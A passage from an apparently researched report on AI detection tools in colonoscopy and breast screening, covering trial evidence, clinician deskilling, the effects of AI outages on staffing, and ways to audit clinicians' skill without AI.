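None of these differences is statistically significant, but the trials do not rule out a benefit from AI. Two of the four intervals include a gain of eight points. Lux and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of nine points, and later calculated that confirming the much smaller difference they found would take more than 6,000 patients per group. A weighted average of the four differences is 2.4 points (−0.6 to 5.4). This probably underestimates AI's general benefit, because these trials were included here for having found little.

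ADR can also miss a benefit because it doesn't count serrated lesions. In the Asia-Pacific trial, doctors found sessile serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with CADe and 6.0% without it. They found advanced adenomas in fewer patients with CADe (5.5%) than without it (7.6%), but chance could explain that difference. The Taiwanese and German trials found no improvement in the detection of serrated lesions.

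### The American study of whole hospitals

The best evidence on routine use is a study of veterans' hospitals, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026). The Veterans Health Administration chose at random which facilities received GI Genius first. ADR rose by about 4.9 points at the equipped facilities relative to the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, the odds ratio was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28).

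GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* quotes Dominitz as saying that even doctors who started with an ADR above 65% improved, which he had not expected. This American result does not support the common explanation that the disappointing trials involved doctors who already found most adenomas and had little left to gain. In the American study, detection of serrated lesions and cancers did not clearly change, and the researchers had no data on advanced adenomas.

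The study counted every colonoscopy at an equipped facility, whether or not the doctor had switched the device on. Its 4.9-point gain is therefore a net figure that includes any harm when doctors worked without AI. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used the device for more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. If the true share was 80% and unassisted detection did not suffer, the software must have added about 6.1 points when it was on. If unassisted detection fell by six points, the software must have added about 7.6 points to produce the same result. The data fit both possibilities, and patients as a group benefited in either case.

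This may not hold for longer periods. The registration reproduced in MedPath's *computer assisted detection neoplasia colonoscopy* measures the change in ADR over six months. Six months is long enough for doctors to start searching less carefully, but probably too short for a slow loss of ability to show.

*Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less rigorous comparison from a Chinese hospital. AI was on almost all the time there, because staff started the software at the beginning of every working day. ADR was 27.3% before the hospital introduced the software and 29.5% afterwards, while the rate for advanced adenomas stayed at just under 6%. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes between the two periods could have raised or lowered these figures.

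### Did exposure to AI depress the control groups?

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that trials overstate the benefit of AI. When a trial randomises patients, the same doctors usually examine both groups. If using AI makes those doctors worse without it, detection falls in the control group and the gap between the groups widens. If detection in the control group had fallen by six points, a measured gain of 8.1 points would mean that AI raised detection only 2.1 points above the doctors' old level.

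Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had been using AI. Some newer studies allow partial tests.

If the idea is right, detection in a control group should fall as the trial goes on. Hsu and colleagues found a control ADR of 52.9% in the first half of their trial and 53.7% in the second. The interval for the change is roughly −7 to +8 points, so a drop of six points is still possible. The comparison would also miss an early drop, because the trial lasted almost three years and the first half would already include it.

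Records from the four Taiwanese hospitals before the trial help show whether detection dropped early. The hospitals' ADRs in the national screening programme between 2019 and 2021 were 51.4%, 56.1%, 56.6% and 70.7%. During the trial, the control ADR was 57.4% among patients with a positive stool test, the group most like those in the programme. This looks similar to the earlier level, although the right average of the earlier rates depends on how many patients each hospital contributed.

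The American study is a stronger test because its control doctors worked at facilities without the devices. The researchers also excluded facilities that had acquired detection software by other routes, so AI could hardly have lowered the skills of many control doctors. The equipped facilities still improved by 4.9 points relative to the control facilities, so most of AI's measured benefit in that system must be real.

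The hypothesis could explain some of the gap between 4.9 and 8 points, but the gain would also be smaller if doctors did not always use the device, or because ordinary work is less closely supervised than a trial. The recent trials with little or no gain also fit the hypothesis poorly. If exposure had lowered the Asia-Pacific control group by six points, the doctors' detection with AI would have been about five points below their original level without AI. Depressed control groups may have inflated the results of some trials, but they are unlikely to explain most of the pooled benefit.

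### How often AI must be on to break even

Suppose that AI raises a doctor's ADR by G points when it is on, compared with the doctor's rate before ever using it, and that the doctor's ADR is L points below that earlier rate when it is off. If the doctor uses AI in a share p of colonoscopies, the average change is:

Change in ADR = p × G − (1 − p) × L

The gains and losses cancel out when p × G equals (1 − p) × L, which gives:

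Break-even share = L ÷ (G + L)

With a gain of 8.1 points and a loss of 6, the break-even share of colonoscopies done with AI is 6 ÷ 14.1, or 43%. A clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall than it did before if it used AI more often than that, and in fewer if it used AI less often.

The table repeats the calculation for the gain in the American study and for the near-zero gain in the Asia-Pacific trial. It also includes a loss of two points, because a general loss of six points looks pessimistic given the Norwegian and Japanese studies.

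| Gain with AI on | Break-even share if the loss is 6 points | Break-even share if the loss is 2 points | Overall change with AI on 50% of the time, loss of 6 | Overall change with AI on 99% of the time, loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 points | 43% | 20% | +1.1 points | +8.0 points |
| 4.9 points | 55% | 29% | −0.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 0.8 points | 88% | 71% | −2.6 points | +0.7 points |

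When AI is used in 99% of colonoscopies, even a large loss of skill hardly affects the average ADR. In a unit that performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year, 50 would be done without AI, and a six-point loss would mean that doctors missed adenomas in about three more patients. In the other 4,950, doctors would find adenomas in about 400 more patients if AI raises ADR by 8.1 points, or about 40 more if it raises ADR by 0.8 points. Doctors who almost never work without AI might lose more than six points, but even with a gain of 0.8 points, the loss would have to reach 79 points to cancel it out, which is more than most doctors' ADR.

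If the gain is zero, the break-even share is 100%. Any loss then makes patients worse off on average unless the AI is always on, in which case they gain nothing.

The 43% figure assumes the trials' 8.1-point gain was over the doctors' original detection rate. If the control-group hypothesis were correct, the gain over that rate would be only 2.1 points, and the break-even share would rise to 6 ÷ 8.1, or 74%. In the Polish data, detection was 3.1 points below its old level even on days with AI, so if AI caused the whole fall, no amount of AI use would make up for the loss.

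ADR is also the measure least favourable to AI here. The pooled trials found a small gain in advanced neoplasia, and the Polish study found no loss of advanced adenomas on days without AI. If only these lesions counted, AI would improve detection overall, however often doctors used it. Both results are uncertain, though, and neither the Chinese hospital nor the Asia-Pacific trial found more advanced adenomas with AI.

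### Who gains and who loses

An average can improve while some patients do worse. If a clinic uses AI for half of its colonoscopies, and ADR rises by 8.1 points with AI and falls by six points without it, the clinic's overall ADR rises by about one point. But the half of patients examined without AI get a worse examination than if the clinic had never bought the software, and most will not know it.

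Lost detection skill puts patients most at risk where the same doctors regularly switch between working with and without AI. A clinic might have one AI device for several rooms, or its doctors might spend part of the week at a smaller hospital that has none. The risk is greatest where AI also adds little, because the gains for patients who get it are then too small to offset the losses for those who don't. The risk is much lower in a unit that has AI in every room and loses it only during an occasional outage.

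A clinic that can equip only half of its rooms with AI could give the devices to the same doctors every day instead of rotating everyone through those rooms. The other doctors would not get the benefit of AI, but they also could not lose skill from using it. Reserving AI for screening patients would be riskier if the same doctors also examine people with symptoms, because any loss of skill would then affect patients who already have a reason to worry.

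AI assistance can also lead to procedures that patients don't need. In the Taiwanese study, 10.4% of patients in the CADe group had findings that called for another colonoscopy in three to five years under American guidelines, compared with 7.2% in the control group. Some of these extra examinations will prevent a cancer, but many will be for tiny adenomas that would have done no harm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also reports a relative increase of 11% to 39% in the removal of harmless polyps across pooled trials, although the Taiwanese and American studies found no clear increase.

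### What the guidelines recommend

In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against CADe. Zhou explains that the association had very low certainty about CADe's effect on bowel cancer and deaths from it. Hsu and colleagues add that it was also concerned about the resources needed to remove low-risk polyps. The Polish study played no part in the decision because it came out several months after the AGA published its guideline.

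Other bodies have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. Lux and colleagues note that a guideline in the *British Medical Journal* advises against using CADe, while the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that, as of September 2026, clinical guidance made no definitive recommendation for or against CADe, and no randomised trial had shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths.

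Some health systems are adopting AI anyway. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the Veterans Health Administration based its decision to buy devices for all of its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, on the study's results and the survey of doctors. If the break-even calculation is roughly right, equipping every site is safer than equipping some of them, because fewer doctors will alternate between working with and without AI. But equipping every site also removes the unexposed control group that made the study so informative. Evidence on cancer itself will have to come from other studies, and Calafiore reports that a large cluster-randomised trial is under way in Europe to measure it.

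## Cover and staffing when AI is unavailable

Even a hospital with AI in every room will sometimes have to work without it. An endoscopist whose CADe fails can finish the examination alone, so the main concern is what the endoscopist misses. A breast screening service that has replaced one of its two readers with AI may also have too few people to read the mammograms.

### How AI becomes unavailable

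The causes of AI being unavailable differ in how much warning they give and how long they last. The entries for faults, cyberattacks and unsuitable patients draw on published accounts, and the others are estimates.

| Cause | Notice | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Software or network fault | None | Usually hours, sometimes days |
| Cyberattack | None | Weeks or months |
| Recall, or suspension because accuracy has changed | None, or a few days | Weeks, until a corrected version is ready |
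| Lapsed licence or discontinued product | Months, if someone tracks the contract | Until renewal or replacement |
| Patient outside the approved use | From booking, or once staff have taken the images | One examination |
| Clinician switches it off | The clinician decides | One examination, or indefinitely |
| Shift at a site without AI | Days or weeks, from the rota | One shift or longer |

In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology IT failures lasted 12 hours or more. According to the article, radiologists who work after hours are more likely to encounter these failures, when fewer colleagues are around to help.

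Outages caused by cyberattacks last much longer. On 14 May 2021, ransomware hit Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health system. *The Impact of the Cyberattack on Radiology Systems in Ireland* (Anderson and Torreggiani, 2021) describes the national imaging system, which stores scans and lets hospitals share them. Ten days after the attack, the HSE still expected widespread cancellations, particularly in outpatient radiology, according to BreakingNews.ie. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that radiotherapy staff waited four months for consistent access to stored images and used CD-ROMs in the meantime.

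The attack affected screening programmes differently. Medical Independent (2021) reported that cervical screening stopped briefly and resumed on 24 May, while Ocean FM reported that breast screening appointments were going ahead as normal. In late July, a ministerial answer in Dáil Éireann (2021), the lower house of the Irish parliament, attributed reduced capacity in the breast, cervical and bowel programmes to both COVID-19 and the attack, so the attack's share of the disruption is unclear.

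None of these accounts concerns detection software, and an attack that locks up the images stops everyone from reading them. Unassisted skill matters when clinicians can see the images but have no AI. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a 2020 case that comes close to this. After a ransomware attack, the Cleveland Clinic disconnected one of its hospitals from the network. Radiologists there read images on the scanner's own console, wrote reports on paper and communicated by phone and fax. Any AI that depended on the network would have been unavailable.

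AI can also keep running when it is no longer safe to use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had used images about eight years old to set its threshold for recalling women. At the two services that ran these sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks. In live use, such a service would have had to choose between many more recalls and reading without AI.

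For some patients, AI is never available. The system that Kelly and colleagues tested does not accept mammograms of women with breast implants, or those with missing or extra views. In their simulation of AI as a second reader, the number of human readings fell from 249,916 to 133,943. These totals imply that about 9,000 women, or 7%, still needed two human readers. A service that uses this kind of AI must therefore keep some second readers even if the software never fails.

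Commercial causes of AI unavailability are easier to foresee. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Capio S:t Göran in Stockholm, the first hospital to replace the second reader in population-wide breast screening with AI. Staff and outside experts listed risks including shutdowns, rising prices, dependence on the supplier and the end of the product's technical life. The hospital chose to run the AI on its own server, which the researchers consider less exposed to attack than the cloud. Hardner (2026) reports the opposite opinion in the trade press, that recent radiology breaches all involved on-premises systems.

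Clinicians also turn AI off themselves, for example because of false alarms. Several of the 13 Canadian endoscopists whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed tried CADe again every few months to see whether it had improved. None relied on it alone to find polyps. This suggests that in an outage most of them would lose a backup but still search for polyps themselves, although they may rely on CADe more than they realize.

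### What clinicians can do without it

Postponing elective work avoids the risk of a worse examination, but only for as long as patients can safely wait. It suits a fault that lasts an afternoon, but a delay of weeks is harder to justify for someone with bleeding or a positive stool test. Sending colonoscopy patients home on the day also wastes their bowel preparation. The postponed work still has to be done later. In *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyberattack on a teaching hospital, surgery and emergency visits fell sharply in the first week. Clinical activity began to recover in the second, and the return of the imaging archive was associated with a 50% increase.

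A second person watching the monitor, such as an endoscopy nurse, could partly replace CADe, but only for polyps the doctor has brought into view. After months of watching for CADe's green squares, that person may also have stopped searching carefully, and a nurse has other duties during the procedure.

Doctors can inspect the bowel for longer, but this reduces the number of patients on a list. The gaze guidance trial suggests that telling doctors to look at the edges of the screen may help more than telling them to slow down.

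Some cases could go to clinicians who regularly work unassisted, such as the late-career endoscopists who have stopped using CADe. Colonoscopy patients would have to travel or wait to see one of them. Hospitals can send mammograms to another hospital electronically, but a cyberattack that disables the AI may also cut the connection.

Telling staff that the AI is off takes almost no effort and should happen every time. In Du-Crow and colleagues' study, participants searched more of the image when they knew that no computer marks would appear. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* warns that systems that fail silently can keep influencing decisions long after they become unreliable. An endoscopist may not notice that CADe has stopped, but when AI acts as a separate reader of mammograms, a failure is easier to spot because the AI's result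 is missing.

A notice that AI is unavailable may not be enough if clinicians have got into the habit of searching less. Sun recommends structured messages with instructions for staff, and regular simulation drills. In an endoscopy unit, the instructions could be for the doctor to search every fold and the nurse to watch the screen.

No published study appears to have compared these responses or measured detection during an unplanned loss of AI. The Stockholm project proposed 51 actions against 23 risks, but Gerigoorian and colleagues did not test whether any of them worked. The project's seven groups of measures cover areas such as communication, training and IT security, but none is devoted to reserve reading capacity. Basic figures on how often detection AI fails are also hard to find. Draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists would help, since it asks departments to monitor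 processing times and failure rates.

### Breast screening with fewer human readings

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, tested whether AI could reduce this work. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

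*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) gives the final results. Interval cancers here are cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

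| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would be acceptable if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. The trial is good evidence that the reduced reading did not harm patients much, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

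The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The figures in the table imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. Although they found 76 more with AI, only 11 fewer cancers appeared later as interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

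If a service lost its AI and went back to two readers, its results would presumably return to roughly those of the control group. For a service with 100,000 examinations a year, a month's outage would mean about 12 fewer cancers found at screening and about two more interval cancers. This assumes that radiologists who have worked with AI for years still read as well without it, and that there are enough of them for double reading.

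### How many readings an outage adds

Take a service that performs 100,000 examinations a year.

1. With two readers for each, it needs 200,000 readings.
2. A 44% cut leaves 112,000, and the service adjusts its staffing to that number.
3. When the AI fails, it needs 200,000 again. The extra 88,000 are 79% of the 112,000 it has staff for.

If AI cuts radiologists' readings by a share c, an outage raises them by c ÷ (1 − c) from that reduced level. Replacing one of the two readers for every woman cuts readings by 50%, so an outage doubles the work. If AI read half of 100,000 mammograms alone and one radiologist read each of the rest, the service would have staff for 50,000 readings but would need enough for 200,000 in an outage.

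These percentages overstate the extra time because an outage also removes the additional arbitration that AI causes. Cases go to arbitration when readers disagree, and arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, AI increased the number of arbitration readings by 60%. They counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones and found that AI saved 32% of total reader time. By the same formula, an outage would increase reader time by 47%, although the number of ordinary readings would rise by 87%.

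The extra readings in a month's outage would also take a modest amount of time, about 122 hours at one minute each. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses that rate, which allows more time than the 41 seconds Norwegian radiologists took on average. Many of the extra readings would be second readings of low-risk mammograms, which may be quicker than average.

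Reading screening mammograms takes up on average only 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists, who also see patients and perform other examinations. If AI cut that reading by 44% and then became unavailable, resuming it would take about 4% of their time. The share varies widely between centres, however. At one centre with two radiologist positions, screen-reading takes up 21% of working time, so each radiologist would have to find almost half a day a week.

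Whether a service can find this time depends on how it used the time AI saved. In AJMC, Gommers suggests that radiologists could "focus on other clinical tasks", which might shorten waiting times. Those radiologists can return to reading, at the expense of their other patients. A service that used AI to avoid filling vacancies has no reassigned radiologists to call back. This is a realistic prospect because breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes. Ireland's HSE is exploring AI for breast screening partly because of a staff shortage, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026), although the shortage there is of radiographers.

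Suppose that the service in the example can't find any extra readers. It screens about 1,920 women a week and has staff for about 2,150 readings. It could read every mammogram once and give about 12% a second reading, but the rest of the women would depend on a single unassisted radiologist. If it instead required two readers for every mammogram, results would be delayed and the backlog would grow by about 850 women a week, to 3,400 after four weeks and nearly 15,000 after four months. Once the AI was back, clearing the four-week backlog with 10% overtime would take more than four months.

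For an outage of a day or two, waiting for the AI to return is clearly better. In the London test, the median time from screening to the first human reading was about two days, while the AI took 18 minutes. In an outage of several months, a service without reserve readers would have to choose between long delays and a lower standard of reading. It could avoid this by arranging help in advance from services that still use two human readers, or by keeping enough of its own radiologists in practice.

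### Whether human cover has to last indefinitely

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, argued in the Science Media Centre reactions to the Polish study that clinicians should keep their original diagnostic skills because any technology can be compromised. She warned that patients could otherwise end up worse off than before AI arrived. Kelly and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because AI cannot process every mammogram.

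Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the US, is more relaxed about losing old skills. In a November *Newsweek* article, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Chehade once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

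Chehade gives this example from memory and without figures, but the point that a fallback skill can become less necessary is fair. It applies to some AI failures more than others. Better software could learn to read mammograms of women with implants, just as better instruments let surgeons deal with complications, but improving the software doesn't help while it is switched off. The hospital then needs a backup, such as a second AI system from another supplier on separate equipment, and a cyberattack might disable both. Surgeons also still needed the old skill during the years when surgical technology was catching up.

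Others think attachment to human reading is itself a risk. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) criticises two radiologists who want AI to take over paperwork and leave the images to them. "But paperwork never missed a cancer," she writes. "The reading did." Her argument supports using AI whenever it works, but it does not show that a service can do without people who can read mammograms when it fails. The Swedish results she relies on also came from a system in which radiologists read every mammogram.

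There is a strong case for keeping some human cover for now, but a service could reduce it as outages become shorter, the AI accepts more patients and independent backups work reliably in drills. Cutting cover before these improvements would be much riskier, because new breast radiologists take years to train. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, a response to a British trial of AI in breast screening, warns that the technology will not meet the immediate need for more breast radiologists.

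## Keeping and checking competence without AI

Clinicians who cover for AI can protect patients only if they can still find lesions without it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers and professional bodies have proposed several safeguards, but no published trial appears to have tested whether any of them preserves clinicians' unassisted detection skill over months of AI use.

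In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI. The market research firm Ipsos questioned 355 American clinicians for the survey in mid-March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*.

Lenharo describes the 77% as doctors who fear for their own skills, but the published question is about deskilling in general. The difference matters because, in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, but only 28% were that concerned about themselves. Both surveys measured worry about skill loss and did not test detection.

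### Working with the AI switched off

AI-off practice means scheduled routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Van de Sande and colleagues propose it to maintain unaided detection. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have periodic AI-off sessions, structured assessments and teaching on serrated lesions. The reasoning is that people keep a skill if they keep using it, and the studies of pilots support this.

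The Polish study gives reason to doubt that time without AI is enough to maintain skill. Its doctors did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, far more than a practice scheme would probably schedule. If exposure to AI caused the fall in their adenoma detection rate (ADR), this regular unassisted work did not prevent it. The change in patients may have caused the fall instead, in which case the study gives no sign that the doctors needed practice.

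Practice may work better with feedback, such as running the software on a recording afterwards to show the doctor what they missed. A reminder to search every fold would be easier to provide and might be enough if the problem is reduced effort. Nobody has established how many unassisted examinations a year an endoscopist needs to stay competent.

### Deciding first, and knowing that the AI can be wrong

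Other safeguards leave the AI on. One is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, recommends this order in the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*: "Do the work first, consult AI second." This is easy to arrange for still images because the software can withhold its result until the reader has entered an opinion.

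A live colonoscopy has no such pause. A manufacturer could delay the green square by a second or two to give the doctor a chance to notice the polyp first, but some polyps would leave the view before the square appeared. The doctor could instead inspect each stretch of bowel unaided and then again with the software on, but this would lengthen every examination.

Another option is to warn clinicians about the AI's errors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that psychological nudges could help, citing Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*. In that study, people searched mammograms with computer prompts that were sometimes wrong. Telling them about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance.

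That result is encouraging for automation bias, since the warning worked while the prompts were on. The experiments do not show whether warnings preserve skill, because they did not test people without the software after long use. A warning may also become less effective once a clinician has seen it hundreds of times.

### Why checking one doctor takes years

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit results with and without AI separately. A combined figure could hide weak performance without AI. A doctor with an unassisted ADR of 28% who gains 8.1 percentage points from the software would pass the American target of 35% on assisted examinations.

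Separate figures solve that problem, but they are too imprecise for judging individuals. Suppose a doctor's true ADR without AI is 28.4%, the Polish starting rate, and the clinic audits 100 unassisted colonoscopies. The standard error, which measures how much chance alone moves the result, is:

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points either way, so the audit could show anything from about 20% to 37%.

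Chance affects both rates when two such audits are compared. If the doctor's true rate has not changed, the second rate will still be at least six points below the first about one time in six. If the true rate has fallen to 22.4%, as in Poland, the difference will be statistically significant only about one time in six.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the clinic would need this many examinations in each period:

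n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection.

Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) gives an idea of how long this would take. It reports that 55 physicians performed nearly 18,600 colonoscopies in 11 months, an average rate of about 370 per physician per year.

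| Share of the doctor's work without AI | Unassisted colonoscopies per year | Time to reach 820 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 2.2 years |
| Half | 185 | 4.4 years |
| One in ten | 37 | 22 years |
| One in twenty | 18 | 44 years |

An audit of a doctor who does one examination in ten without AI might not reach a result before the doctor retires. Larger falls take fewer examinations to detect. If the ADR halved to 14.2%, about 130 in each period would be enough. Auditing individual doctors can therefore detect a very large fall in ADR, but not one of the size the Polish study reported.

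### Pooled results, test sets and video

Pooling results across doctors is the simplest way to get enough examinations. To reach 820 per period, nineteen doctors would need about 43 each. A department as busy as Northwestern's would collect 820 in about five months if it turned the AI off for one examination in ten.

A pooled figure cannot identify which doctors have declined. The figure of 820 is based on the assumption that all doctors change by a similar amount, so the audit needs more doctors if some change much more than others. A change in the patients can also affect the pooled figure, so a department would need figures from a similar department without AI for comparison.

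Running charts such as CUSUM can show sooner whether a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) has fallen. Such a chart would need about 190 unassisted examinations on average to distinguish an ADR of 28.4% from one of 22.4%, with a one-in-ten chance of error in each direction. At 37 examinations a year, that would still take about five years, and the calculation assumes the doctor's earlier rate is known exactly.

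A fixed test set, like the one in the PERFORMS scheme for British breast screening, gives a result the same day, and changes in the patients a doctor sees don't affect it. But people try hard when they know they are being scored, so a doctor who searches less on ordinary days could pass each time. A test based on video clips also doesn't measure how well a doctor handles the colonoscope.

Recordings of routine work come closer to measuring habits. Northwestern's software detects when the colonoscope reaches the far end of the bowel, when the doctor starts to withdraw it and when the doctor removes a polyp. The withdrawal times it measured closely matched those nurses recorded. It also counts the polyps removed and tracks how often the doctor used the recommended technique for small ones.

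Auditing inspection time requires fewer examinations than auditing ADR because each examination yields a number of minutes instead of a yes or no. If inspection times have a standard deviation of three minutes, an audit could detect a one-minute fall with about 140 examinations in each period. However, the gaze guidance trial showed that time is only part of searching, so a fuller score would also include how much of the lining the camera exposed.

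Rajesh Keswani, who led the Northwestern study, is undecided about deskilling. He says doctors may come to rely on AI too much, or AI may "teach us about blind spots". His tool assesses an examination only after it ends, so doctors cannot rely on it while they search.

A clinic could reasonably track pooled ADR to look for a general decline, use video to check individual technique, and give test sets only to doctors whose technique has changed. This combination is also untested.

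### What endoscopy societies recommend

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has the most detailed professional guidance. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, makes six recommendations. The society published them online in December 2025 and in its journal in 2026, but the experts voted on them in February 2025, before the Polish study appeared.

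| Recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Doctors who use AI need basic competency in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| They need a basic understanding of AI concepts | 90% |
| Educational programmes should include practical training on approved systems | 99% |
| Doctors should know about biases such as automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss AI after seeing it err | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
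| Units should monitor indicators such as ADR before, during and after implementation | 92% |

These percentages measure agreement among experts. The taskforce found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, and it found no study of how to train doctors to interact better with AI.

The last recommendation comes closest to a check on unassisted skill. A unit's ADR before it introduces AI is necessarily unassisted, but the recommendation does not specify whether the AI should be on or off for later measurements. A unit could therefore follow it by measuring only assisted examinations and miss a decline in unassisted skill. The recommendation also sets no minimum number of examinations and no threshold for concern.

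Mori and colleagues add in the explanatory text that units could stop using AI if unwanted effects appear. They also suggest that a washout period without AI might be necessary to see how AI has affected the doctors.

A washout period without AI could reveal lost ability, but it might miss a drop in search effort if doctors start searching thoroughly again within a few weeks of working alone. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 8.1 percentage points, doctors would also miss adenomas in about 66 more patients over 820 examinations without it.

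In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, a letter on the curriculum, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may reshape skills without eroding them. They compare AI to the scope guide, a display of the colonoscope's position inside the patient. Trainees learn to combine the display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is absent. The letter gives no figures on how well they adapt.

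Lei and colleagues also want simulations in which the AI and the doctor disagree. These would teach doctors to resist automation bias but would not show what they can find without AI. The letter proposes further measures alongside ADR, including false alarms and lesions that appear between examinations. These lesions matter most to patients, but they are too rare and appear too late to show that one doctor's skill is declining.

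Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) are less concerned about losing skills in *Reply to Lei et al* than might be expected, given that Mori and Kopylov had both written about deskilling in colonoscopy. They point out that calculators save time but may erode arithmetic skills, and that people usually accept such trade-offs. They would protect "life-critical" skills, such as resuscitation, through simulation and psychological methods.

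Mori and colleagues leave open whether finding polyps is one of those skills. A missed adenoma is not an emergency, but it can lead to cancer. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked more generally at a conference that Tanner covered, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Polyp detection seems a clear candidate until an independent backup for CADe exists.

Other guidance focuses less on unassisted performance. Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, list minimum standards that include operating the software, knowing its limits and explaining it to patients. They also call for continued training in core detection skills but do not propose a test. *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025), a World Endoscopy Organization statement by 14 experts from 11 countries, mainly covers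 data protection, legal responsibility and fairness.

### Certification and the example of pilots

No certifying body appears to require clinicians who use detection AI to prove that they can still detect lesions without it, though some rules require recent practice. American radiologists who interpret mammograms must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months, and British screening readers must read at least 5,000 a year. Readings done with software count towards the American total, so a radiologist could meet it without reading any mammograms without software.

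Airline pilots face stricter checks. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that medicine could learn from the simulator tests that pilots must pass every six months. American and European rules also require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before they carry passengers. Landings in an approved simulator can count.

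The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study were making about ten landings in 90 days, more than the required three, yet a quarter of them flew outside the limits for keeping a licence. Meeting a practice minimum evidently does not guarantee good performance, so the regular test is the more useful part of the aviation model for medicine.

Wachter also suggests designing AI tools that periodically test or coach their users. Between patients, for example, a CADe system could show a doctor recorded clips without its marks, score the answers and then show the marks. Doctors would get regular practice with feedback, and every patient would still be examined with AI.

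### What the law requires

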